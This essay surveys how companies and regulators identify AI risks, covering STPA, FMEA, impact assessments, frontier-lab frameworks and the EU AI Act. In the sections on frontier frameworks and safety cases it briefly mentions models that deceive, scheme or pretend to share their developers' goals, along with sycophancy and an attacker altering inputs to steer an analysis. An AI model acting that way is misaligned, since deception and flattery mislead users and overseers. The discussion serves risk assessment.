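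People at four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews. They usually began by listing possible harms, using published research and their own best and worst cases. Meanwhile, engineers tested whether a model worked less well for some groups. The people involved didn't share a definition of risk. One product manager said that sociologists thought in terms of harm and engineers often in terms of failure.

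Getting the risks addressed was harder than listing them. The people who found the risks often worked outside the product teams and had to persuade them to act. Companies judged the product teams on what they launched, and one ethics analyst said that "they just want to launch the product". Some reviews were optional. A few of the recommended fixes would have taken months or years, and there was no clear rule about which ones had to be made before launch, so that usually depended on the product team's priorities.

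Often nobody knew who was responsible for a fix. One product manager described datasets that a company uses to test several products for harmful output. It was unclear whether the research team or the managers of those products should check that such a dataset represents the products' users. An analyst pointed out that the team assessing a component may have no authority to change it. Other teams were deciding for themselves what was fair enough, and a programme manager who worried about the consequences asked, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

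Hazard analysis faces similar problems. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed practitioners about how they look for hazards in AI products. The obstacles included pressure to beat competitors to market, unsupportive company cultures, a shortage of suitable tools, and analysis methods that didn't fit modern software development. The study was small. Rismani and colleagues report eight interviews, while Martelaro and colleagues' slides on the project mention 11, along with nine survey responses.

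The poor fit is partly due to timing. In the process Martelaro and colleagues describe, a mixed group brainstorms hazards, a smaller group of safety engineers turns the results into a formal analysis, and the mitigations typically come late in development. Meanwhile, the developers keep changing the product. If they release a new version every week and nobody updates the analysis, the engineers may design safeguards for an outdated version.

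### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

Rismani and colleagues also asked their interviewees whether safety engineering methods would help. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten. None of the interviewees had a background in safety engineering, so their answers are first impressions.

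They liked the ordered steps of FMEA, and some already did something similar. They found it easy to name failures, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer areas, but doubted they could name them all. They also found it hard to divide a large model into functions. When scoring a failure's effect, they wanted to know whose interests counted, since a failure can matter a great deal to a user while hardly affecting the company.

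They liked how the STPA diagram connects a model to the people and other software around it. One researcher said this revealed several places to intervene, and a manager thought the diagram would also keep the search from growing endlessly. But STPA was less familiar than FMEA and needed more cooperation between teams, and people wanted evidence that it worked before they tried it. Another researcher had found it very difficult to get colleagues to write down a model of their entire system, which STPA more or less requires.

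One product manager thought both methods were so far from the company's engineering culture that "you would need to hire an entirely new type of person". That may be right, but it is a weak argument against the methods. Rismani and colleagues note that makers of cars and medical devices adopted safety engineering alongside changes in regulation and in how they organised their work.

### What has changed since 2022

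The interviews are now more than four years old. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is more recent. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with practitioners.

Companies have become more organised. In the early studies, a developer might discover a bias by chance or raise it in casual conversation. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular fairness testing and standard documentation, and a few companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

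However, more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies put building and launching products ahead of this work. More than 100 report that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract to apply to a real project. Some also describe people misusing tools. In one, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. So a company can hire specialists, buy tools and fill in documents without changing its products much, which Deng and colleagues call "symbolic compliance".

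These figures are counts of papers, not companies, and researchers who study workplaces often look for problems. A complaint could appear in 120 papers even if it had become much less serious. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia. Most of the papers studied older kinds of machine learning, so the review provides little evidence about companies that build products with generative AI.

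Deng and colleagues found that the work is more likely to last when a company builds it into steps that developers already go through, such as product reviews and launch approvals. Teams also became more willing to invest in it once customers asked for it. In two of the studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support only when managers could see that customers wanted it.

### Data scientists who skipped the form

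A company's staff can also ignore a good process. Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation, and interviewed its data scientists and members of its governance team. The governance team had written templates and training materials and coached people in using them.

The templates made little difference in the study by Nahar and colleagues. One data scientist skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her current task. Another team completed its templates after the work was finished, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage had led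 people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so they dismissed it when their own project involved neither.

The study covered one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they couldn't record. But the finding is awkward for supporters of impact assessment. They tend to respond to poor assessments by improving the form, and these data scientists had a decent form and people to help them with it.

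Nahar and colleagues then tested whether stories could get such people interested. Their results come from 29 practitioners, mostly people with no particular commitment to responsible AI, who each looked for harms in a project of their own. Each did two tasks, using two of the fairness goals in Microsoft's template in random order. Participants saw no stories during the first task. For the second, a language model gave each of them two short stories about harm their own system might cause. One group got ordinary stories, while the other got what the researchers call "sticky stories", designed to be concrete, surprising and severe, like the one about David and the lift.

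| Average per person | Ordinary stories: first task | Ordinary stories: second task | Sticky stories: first task | Sticky stories: second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm not listed in the first task | – | 0.31 | – | 1.38 |

On the second task, people with sticky stories spent about twice as long as people with ordinary ones, and about three times as long as they had spent on the first. That is a large effect for two short stories. Nahar and colleagues call the difference tenfold, but this describes at most the increase in time from the first task to the second (11.2 minutes against 0.8).

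One participant, who worked on software that writes code, thought the risks in this area were very low. They spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading the sticky stories, the participant called them implausible but then conceded that the software might favour English and work less well on other people's code.

People may slow down because they are confused, so more time doesn't necessarily mean better analysis. The sticky stories covered more varied harms than the ordinary ones, so participants may have taken some of the new categories directly from the stories. Participants also thought aloud with a researcher present throughout, which is not how people usually fill in forms at work.

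The experiment measured only what people listed. Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had done anything as a result, and nine replied. All six from the sticky group described changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Of the three from the other group, one had changed nothing and one had only a vague intention to use AI more responsibly. The third had not yet acted on plans for future work, but had passed on lessons from the study to the organisation's responsible AI team. This is encouraging, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked the answers.

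The experiment used an impact assessment form, so it doesn't show whether hazard analysis would interest the same people more. An engineer might find drawing a control diagram more like normal work than answering a question about stereotypes. But someone who resents filling in a two-page form is unlikely to welcome a method that takes several days.

### From a concern to a constraint

Impact assessment and hazard analysis also give developers different results. An impact assessment typically produces concerns and commitments. In Microsoft's hospital example, the team commits to comparing the predicted stays of low-income patients, who might lose their beds too early, with those of other patients. The commitment does not specify who will make the comparison, when, how large a disparity would matter, or what happens to patients in the meantime.

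STPA produces constraints. For the same system, one might be that the software must not release a bed until a nurse has confirmed that the patient is ready to leave. A tester can check this by letting a predicted stay run out without a confirmation and seeing whether the software releases the bed. An analyst can also trace the constraint to the unsafe control action it prevents (releasing the bed of someone who still needs it), which could lead to a hazard (a patient who needs hospital care has no bed) and then to a loss (the patient is injured or dies).

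The trace is most valuable later, when people have forgotten why the constraint exists. For example, a manager might want to remove the confirmation a year after launch because it delays admissions. Without the trace, the manager would see the confirmation as just an extra step and wouldn't know which patients it protects.

Keeping such links up to date is tedious, and many teams keep their STPA results in Word or Excel, where links are easily lost. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes storing the losses, hazards and constraints as code alongside the product's own software. In one example, a programmer can't create a component without linking it to at least one safety responsibility, though the programmer could choose any responsibility just to get the code to run.

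Even experts miss links between hazards and losses. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues used a language model to check examples from the *STPA Handbook*, it suggested a link that Leveson and Thomas had left out. The handbook's radiation therapy example includes the hazard that someone other than the patient receives unnecessary radiation, but doesn't connect it to the loss "Physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment".

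Impact assessors could adopt the same discipline. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* requires each safety constraint to include a condition that someone can measure or test, suggest a way to verify it, and identify who or what is responsible. Under these rules, the hospital team's commitment might become: "Each month, the data team compares errors between income groups. If the software underestimates low-income patients' stays by half a day more than other patients' stays, the product manager switches off automatic bed allocation." This is as testable as the constraint about the nurse. The hospital needs both, because the nurse's confirmation wouldn't reveal that the software keeps underestimating stays for the same group.

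STPA doesn't fully solve the problem of ownership either. The constraint "The software must not release a bed" identifies a controller in the system, but a company also has to decide which employee will build the safeguard and who can delay the launch if it isn't ready. The interview studies give no reason to think that a hurried product team would be more willing to act on a safety engineer's constraint than on an ethicist's concern, and they didn't measure how many findings of each kind led to a change. The main argument for hazard analysis here is that a developer who wants to act on its findings will know what to do.

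### Shortening the list

A thorough hazard analysis soon produces more findings than a developer can act on. Raeisdanaei and colleagues consider a small system with 20 control actions. Each could be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe control action could have four types of loss scenario, so the analysis could produce up to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The analysis of the hiking chatbot began with over a thousand hazards.

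In STPA, the search for unsafe control actions is complete when every action in the diagram has an entry for each of the four types, even if the entry is "not applicable". The search for loss scenarios has no such limit, because the analyst can always think of another reason why a nurse might be distracted. A sensible rule would be to stop when new scenarios no longer lead to new constraints. If the first ten reasons for a missed confirmation all call for the same safeguard, looking for an eleventh is unlikely to be worth the time.

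This also suggests grouping the results by remedy rather than by cause. A tired nurse, a nurse covering two wards and a nurse who has gone home might be separate entries in a list of causes, but they share one remedy, since the software should keep the bed in all three cases. Developers need the shorter list of remedies, and the analyst can keep the list of causes in case somebody proposes a different remedy.

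Ranking hazards is harder. The practitioners Martelaro and colleagues studied often ranked them by severity and probability, but the probability may be little more than a guess. One of Rismani and colleagues' interviewees complained that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". If a harm would affect 1,000 people when it happened, it would affect 100 on average at 10% and 900 at 90%. If another harm of equal severity will affect about 400, the guess determines which ranks first. When the range is this wide, it makes more sense to start with the most severe harms that no other safeguard would prevent, and to make the easy fixes immediately.

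Nahar and colleagues were more drastic and had a language model choose the two most severe stories. Two stories can get someone's attention, but they are a poor basis for deciding what to fix, because dull problems like a stale sensor reading would seldom be among them. The team should record who decided to leave out each item and why. Testing often reveals new hazards, as Martelaro and colleagues point out, and one of them may make an old entry look more serious.

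### Handing the analysis to a language model

Language models can do much of the tedious work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control diagram from an aircraft braking example in the *STPA Handbook*, and had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful. Two earlier studies had found that at most about half of a model's output was correct.

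The result for loss scenarios is much weaker than it looks. The researchers' prompt included hazards from other systems, which also appear in the handbook chapter, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. One described a satellite that couldn't collect scientific data, although the analysis was of an aircraft's brakes. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. Only 27 of the 50 scenarios were both useful and about the aircraft's hazards. The handbook may also have been in the model's training data.

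Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o and would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the reviewers' scores illustrate how easy it is to approve a plausible sentence in the correct format, especially near the end of a long list. Better models won't remove this danger and may make it worse. Reviewing 320 scenarios at five minutes each would take about 27 hours, and a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the first hundred will be tempted to skim the rest. Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem with tools for interpreting models, where data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour.

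The reviewers also assessed only what the model wrote, and a correct list can still omit a fatal hazard. Engineers could list hazards themselves before they see the model's list, so that they can notice what it missed. A manager could also add a few deliberate errors to the model's list to check whether anyone is reading it.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to its own AI tool for STPA, treating the tool as a system that could cause harm. The controllers included the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer in charge. The dangers identified included a model that invents a safety standard, a constraint too vague to test, a report that someone emails before resolving its errors, and a system description that an attacker has altered to steer the analysis. The tool also needed a record of which model had written what, because nobody could investigate a mistake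 without one.

They turned these findings into 29 rules and built many of them into the software. For every control action and every type of unsafe control action, the program creates a blank entry, which the model must fill in or mark as not applicable, with a reason. Automatic checks flag vague words such as "adequate" and "timely". If errors remain, the program won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer writes down a justification for overriding the block.

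To test the rules, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations or sounding too confident, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 with no rules and 1.85 with the 21 rules about how to write an analysis. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The other eight rules, on matters such as keeping records, didn't raise the score either, but single requests like these couldn't show whether good records help.

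The number of unsafe control actions found depended heavily on the model. On three systems (emergency braking for cars, a medical infusion pump and automatic landing for drones), GPT-4o found an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. A company could therefore make its list about four times as long by switching models. The longer list might be more thorough or more repetitive, and no safety experts had analysed the same systems for comparison.

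Blank entries also can't help with anything missing from the control diagram, which the model draws too. If the model leaves out the patient's family, the program won't create entries for what they do. In a separate problem, DeepSeek-V3, one of the five models tested, gave eight answers that broke off partway. The tool recorded them as "not applicable" and noted the fault in its files. That kept the program running, but an engineer who read only the report could mistake the fault for a judgement that the action was safe.

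Automation saves the most time on writing, which was seldom what kept findings from changing a product. The interviewees lacked authority, time and cooperation from product teams, and a longer list of findings would give them more to negotiate over. Automation could also make indifference harder to spot. The team that filled in its templates after finishing the work still had to read the questions. A language model could now complete the templates in minutes, with detailed and sensible answers that nobody on the team has thought about.

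## General-purpose models, which have no fixed use

Every analysis so far has started with a particular product, such as a hospital's bed planner or a building's lift software. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such product to analyse. Within weeks of release, the same model might be running a pharmacy's chatbot, a school's homework tutor and a program that sorts benefit claims, and its developer may never hear of any of them.

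An impact assessor therefore has no specific use or population to enter in the first part of the forms. "Anyone, for anything" would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the assessor judge whether a mistake would waste a minute or put someone in hospital. An engineer attempting an FMEA has no list of functions, so can't say what would count as a failure. Suppose a pharmacy uses the model, and it tells a customer the correct adult dose of a painkiller. Whether it has failed depends on whether the customer was asking about a child, and on whether the pharmacy wanted it to answer such questions at all.

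Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers developed methods like HAZOP and FMEA for bounded, predictable systems. They add that the system boundary is hard to draw when businesses adapt one model for many sectors and combine it with other companies' software. This affects STPA too, since an analyst can't draw a control structure for a product that hasn't been built yet.

The methods become usable again once the pharmacy designs its chatbot. But by then the developer has chosen the training data and built in some of the safeguards. If it has also published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't take them back.

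### Operational design domains

Khlaaf proposes defining a use for these models by borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the *operational design domain*, which describes the conditions in which designers intend a system to work. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow, so its makers state where and when it should drive and look for hazards within those limits. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that its risks are "intractable" to evaluate.

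Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories. The right-hand column applies them to the pharmacy.

| Category | What the assessor considers | Pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, education or health | Human health |
| Users and agents | People who build, use or oversee the system, or whose data it handles | A parent asking about medicine |
| Vector | The part of the system a hazard comes from, such as the data, model or interface | A chat window that doesn't ask the patient's age |
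| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Age |
| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect, including data, money and staff | Customers' health records |

The assessor fixes the domain and the part of the system under study, then works through combinations of the other categories. Here, combining a parent, a chat window and age suggests the hazard that the chatbot recommends an adult dose for a child. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a faulty calculation in a self-driving car produces an invalid speed limit and the car accelerates out of control. In another, a worker labelling data for a marketing system has to read material that promotes hate crimes against people of the worker's gender identity, and may suffer long-term mental illness. An FMEA could have found the hazard in the car and an impact assessment could have found the hazard to the worker, so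 the categories combine the two approaches.

Khlaaf's sample lists contain 16 roles for people, 6 broad vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. That makes 16 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 12,768 combinations for one domain, or about 217,000 for all 17 domains on the list. Most would be irrelevant to a pharmacy, and a team could dismiss them in batches, but a developer trying to cover every domain would need to know each one well enough to decide which combinations to dismiss.

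Khlaaf instead asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because even a risk common to several fields can have different causes and consequences in each. A developer that releases a model for any use could follow this rule by approving a few uses and forbidding the rest, but it would lose most of its customers. Or it could leave the assessments to the businesses that build products with the model. The second option suits the pharmacy, which knows who will use the model and what they will ask about. But the developer would then release the model without having looked for hazards itself.

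Some dangers also have little to do with the intended use. Khlaaf's list of users and agents has no entry for an attacker, and somebody who wants help with a weapon could ask the homework tutor as easily as the pharmacy product. The designers of each product can try to make it refuse, but the model's developer can't count on all of them to succeed.

Khlaaf could reply that nobody should release a model for every use, just as no regulator would approve an aircraft for every kind of flight. That reply would be consistent and may be right. But companies have already released such models, and hundreds of millions of people use them, so somebody still has to look for the dangers that are present however a model is used.

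### Starting from dangerous capabilities

Developers of the most capable models identify risks from what a model can do. A team might begin with a severe outcome, such as a biological attack. It works out who might attempt one and what usually stops them, such as a lack of expert knowledge. It then tests whether the model could make up for that lack and compares the result with a threshold set in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back.

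The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls such a plan an "if-then commitment". In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage risks as their models improved. Several developers also applied extra safeguards to new models that year because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

According to Bengio and colleagues, threat modelling and risk taxonomies are two prominent ways of identifying risks from general-purpose AI. They also list expert consultation, forecasting, scenario planning and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. They class impact assessment and STPA as ways to analyse and evaluate risks, although the stages overlap in practice.

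Some of this resembles advice that Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, took from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They strongly recommended taxonomies but only "encouraged" STPA, and they left out techniques developed for hardware reliability. They suggested working forwards from imagined futures, and backwards from a catastrophe by repeatedly asking how it might occur. They also warned that borrowed techniques would not be enough without tests for dangerous capabilities.

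Unlike the two older approaches, a capability-based assessment starts with what a model could help someone do, or do by itself, that would be catastrophic. The harm doesn't require a failure, because a model that gives an attacker accurate instructions is working well. Almost anyone could be at risk, so assessors don't need to list the people affected. This approach is closest to the narrow definition of a hazard as something with an inherent capacity to harm, such as high voltage.

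This question is useful mainly because a developer can investigate it before anyone has built a product. It also directs attention to misuse, which the makers of ordinary models tend to neglect. The pharmacy couldn't run these tests nearly as well because it lacks the specialists and the developer's level of access to the model.

But a capability is only one part of a risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one serves 1,000 vetted customers while the other lets anyone download the weights. Both models cross the same threshold, though the risks are very different. Ziosi and colleagues contrast capability thresholds with the limits that some industries set on the harm itself. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Capabilities are an imperfect substitute for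 such a figure, but a defensible one, because nobody knows how to calculate it reliably for an attack that has never happened.

Testing for dangerous capabilities works worst for harms that need no unusual ability. A program that sorts benefit claims only has to read forms and apply rules, so no such test would flag it, even if it wrongly refused people the money for their rent. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues consider capability thresholds poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' frameworks also put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and on sexual images made without consent.

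Bengio and colleagues made a similar choice. They limited the 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They narrowed the scope to complement other assessments, so the omissions don't mean they consider those harms minor.

A taxonomy could cover more, but like the lists of harms that impact assessors use, it can seem complete when it isn't.

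### Risk identification at three laboratories

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet new laws, describes how the company develops risk scenarios and threat models, then tests for the specific threats they contain. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI currently places these risks in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The outsiders it consults may include academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments, but the list doesn't mention the public or the businesses that build on its models.

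OpenAI thinks that testing a model before release is often a poor way to deal with manipulation risks such as influence campaigns, and that monitoring how people use the model afterwards may work better. The same may be true of many other harms that depend on who is using a model and why.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that can automate or greatly speed up research. The fourth depends partly on use. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access, without making the model more capable. Anthropic also publishes reports that consider capabilities,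 threat models and safeguards together.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes risk identification a separate step before the assessment of inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards). It is nevertheless organised around "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

All three laboratories do more than run a fixed set of tests, and Anthropic now includes deployment in one of its thresholds. But their risk categories still mostly cover catastrophes that an unusually capable model could cause or make easier, so a team following these documents would have little reason to investigate a mediocre program for sorting benefit claims.

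The choice of baseline matters too. Ziosi and colleagues worry that if developers compare each new model only with the previous one, or with a competitor's, the total risk could rise unnoticed. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this in some of their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

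### The objection from safety engineers

A *safety case* sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry began using them formally in 1965, and several AI developers have adopted the idea. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, argue that researchers writing safety cases for frontier AI leave out much of the original method.

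Feakins and colleagues object mainly that researchers define hazards in advance, in terms of capabilities and catastrophes. One influential proposal, for example, defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a goal that doesn't properly express what people want, which is a well-known hazard, would count as one only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. They also ask who decides. Some definitions, they note, would exclude sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, even though it could reinforce bias or cause psychological harm.

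The underlying mistake is to judge severity before looking for hazards. Safety engineers normally identify hazards before rating them, because one that seems minor may turn out to have serious effects. Suppose 100 million people ask a model about medicines, and its advice contributes to the death of one in a million. The resulting 100 deaths would be twice the number in OpenAI's definition, but each would be a separate incident. Bad medical advice also falls outside OpenAI's four categories.

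Feakins and colleagues also object to the timing of risk assessment. Much of the research they review concerns the decision to release a finished model, and the case for release is often that tests found nothing dangerous. A plane is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it passed tests such as those for bird strikes. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training data. This objection applies less to the laboratories' own documents. OpenAI allows for risk assessments during development and after release, and Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings covers models that AI companies use internally.

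The developers' best reply is that they narrowed these frameworks on purpose. Anthropic states that catastrophic risks are not the only important ones, and that its usage policy and research on societal impacts deal with others. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. A good argument for this approach is that a company has a limited number of specialists, and a pandemic could kill more people than all bad chatbot answers combined. Society can also correct many smaller harms after they appear, but might not recover from a catastrophe. The pharmacy also knows more about its customers than the developer does.

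This justifies having a separate framework for catastrophes, but it doesn't show that anyone searches for the remaining harms with the same care. A usage policy that forbids harmful uses doesn't identify how a permitted use might go wrong. Leaving that search to the pharmacy is reasonable only if the developer tells it enough about the model's weaknesses.

Feakins and colleagues don't demonstrate a broader search either. Their example has the top-level claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it covers two hazardous events: weapons capabilities and a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. They show how to organise evidence about those events from development to monitoring after release. This leaves open how a developer should choose a wider list of hazards for a model with no fixed use.

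### Harms that arise between companies

Even if the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and each business defines an operational design domain for its product, harms could still come from how several companies' components work together. Neumann and Singh (2026) call this process a *cascade* in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*.

Their example is an imaginary chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's employees. One employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The software retrieves the employee's recent messages from a database. The messages mention deadlines and working late at night, and an outside AI service classifies this as a mental health crisis, which triggers the company's crisis plan. A language model from another supplier then writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's moment of stress ends up as a high-priority case with a formal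 report.

Each supplier's tests could miss this, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the crisis detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages when its supplier tests them one at a time, but 5% when old messages about deadlines are added. If employees send 2,000 ordinary messages a month, the company will open 100 unnecessary cases instead of 20. Yet the database retrieved the right messages, the language model wrote a reply that would suit a crisis, and the detector's error rate was accurate for the conditions in which its supplier measured it.

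The severity of a mistake can also change when a system passes from its supplier to the organization that uses it. The detector's supplier might have assumed that a false alarm would lead to a friendly phone call, and given it a low severity score in an FMEA. The employer instead turned the alarm into a formal report, which could affect someone's career. The language model's developer may not know that the chatbot exists.

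Neumann and Singh argue that common ways of checking AI systems would miss much of this. An audit of the language model alone leaves out the database, the detector and the crisis plan. An audit of the finished chatbot might reveal that too many employees end up with a formal report, but not why. Publishing the model's weights would still leave the other components hidden.

STPA seems better suited to this than an FMEA of each component, because an analyst could treat the employer and its suppliers as controllers and look for missing feedback between them. Here, nobody tells the detector's supplier what happens after an alarm. But the analyst would need information from every company, and Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list an AI system's dependencies or say who is responsible where they meet. Bengio and colleagues also report that developers, the businesses that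 use their models and other suppliers share limited information with each other.

Neumann and Singh propose research into ways to follow data through the chain and to involve people from its different parts in audits. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often cascades hurt anyone. In the meantime, the employer is best placed to act. It could record what each component receives and returns, test the whole chain with ordinary complaints about work, and require a person to speak to the employee before anyone files a report. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed something, so it would need suppliers to tell it about changes.

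AI agents make hazard analysis harder because they can choose which outside services to use while they work. An agent might use one crisis detector on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, so an analyst can't map the whole chain of services before launch. The employer could limit the agent to a short list of services that it has tested together. That would make the agent less flexible but allow somebody to analyse the system.

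## What laws and standards require

The law can require software suppliers and their customers to look for risks and share some of what they know, even though suppliers may prefer not to disclose how their software can fail, or customers how they use it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses both hazard analysis and impact assessment but assigns them to different organisations. The *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, has to manage the system's risks much as the maker of a physical product would. The *deployer*, which uses the system in its work, sometimes has to carry out an impact assessment.

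These duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The first group is AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, mostly where the AI affects the product's safety. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives welfare benefits.

### The provider's duty and the deployer's duty

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse and consider any risks that emerge after the system goes on sale. It should remove risks through design where technically feasible, add controls for those it can't remove, and give deployers information and training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and the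 provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand.

Product safety follows the same order of remedies, with a warning label as the last resort. The Act doesn't prescribe FMEA, STPA or any other method, so a provider can choose its own. But because Article 9 covers fundamental rights, looking only for component failures won't be enough. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues point out in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) that the EU has placed the protection of rights inside a certification system built for health and safety, and hardly anyone has experience of testing whether products respect rights.

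The deployer's duty comes from Article 27. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must cover:

1. how the deployer will use the system in its own processes
2. how long and how often it will use the system
3. which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect in that setting
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
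5. how people will oversee the system, following the provider's instructions
6. what the deployer will do if those risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer must finish the impact assessment before first using the system, update the assessment when something changes, and notify the national authority that supervises the market.

The Act places this duty on deployers, and *Recital 96*, part of the Act's official explanation, confirms this. Summaries of the Act sometimes assign the duty to developers instead. It applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, lenders that check creditworthiness, and companies that use AI to assess risks and set prices for life or health insurance. An ordinary private company that uses AI to sort job applications doesn't need an assessment under Article 27, although Lewis and colleagues describe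 the duty as mandatory for most deployers of high-risk systems.

Article 27 also excludes AI that manages critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, and AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. The early warning system for sepsis in premature babies would probably count as a medical device. Its provider would then have to manage its risks, but Article 27 wouldn't require the hospital to assess its effect on the babies' rights.

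The six items also omit much of what supporters of impact assessment consider essential. A deployer doesn't have to consult anyone, consider alternatives to AI or explain why it should go ahead. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* describes a six-week period for consulting equality bodies and others, but the final article doesn't include it. Data protection law is stricter in one respect. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* explains that an organisation that finds a high risk to people's rights and has no measures to reduce it must consult the data protection authority, which can order it to stop. Under Article 27, the deployer only has to notify an authority of its results.

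National governments may be able to fill some of these gaps. The legal scholar Eduardo Gill-Pedro argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (2025) that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities can require stricter scrutiny before deployment. Gill-Pedro contrasts this with the Act's duties on providers.

### What can fall between the two duties

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This limit is sensible, since a software company can't hire more caseworkers for a welfare office. But as a result, a risk that depends on both organisations can go unnoticed even if each does its own task properly.

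Imagine a program that flags suspicious benefit claims. It wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants whose documents match, and 10% of those whose documents don't. In the provider's test data, 5% of honest claimants have mismatched documents, so the overall rate of false flags is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

A city then buys the program for a district where many migrants live and 40% of honest claimants have mismatched documents. The rate becomes:

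0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%

Of every 10,000 honest claims, the city will wrongly flag 460 instead of the 145 it might expect. The provider doesn't know who lives in the district, and the city, which does, has no reason to think that mismatched documents matter if it has only the 1.45% figure. The city may also give caseworkers three minutes to review each flag, which the provider never considered when it recommended human review.

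The Act requires some information to pass between the provider and the deployer. The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. In this example, the instructions would probably report performance for people with mismatched documents only if the provider had thought to treat them as a group. The deployer must monitor the system and report risks to the provider, which must consider data from after the launch. An STPA analyst would look for this kind of feedback, but it arrives after the city has started flagging people.

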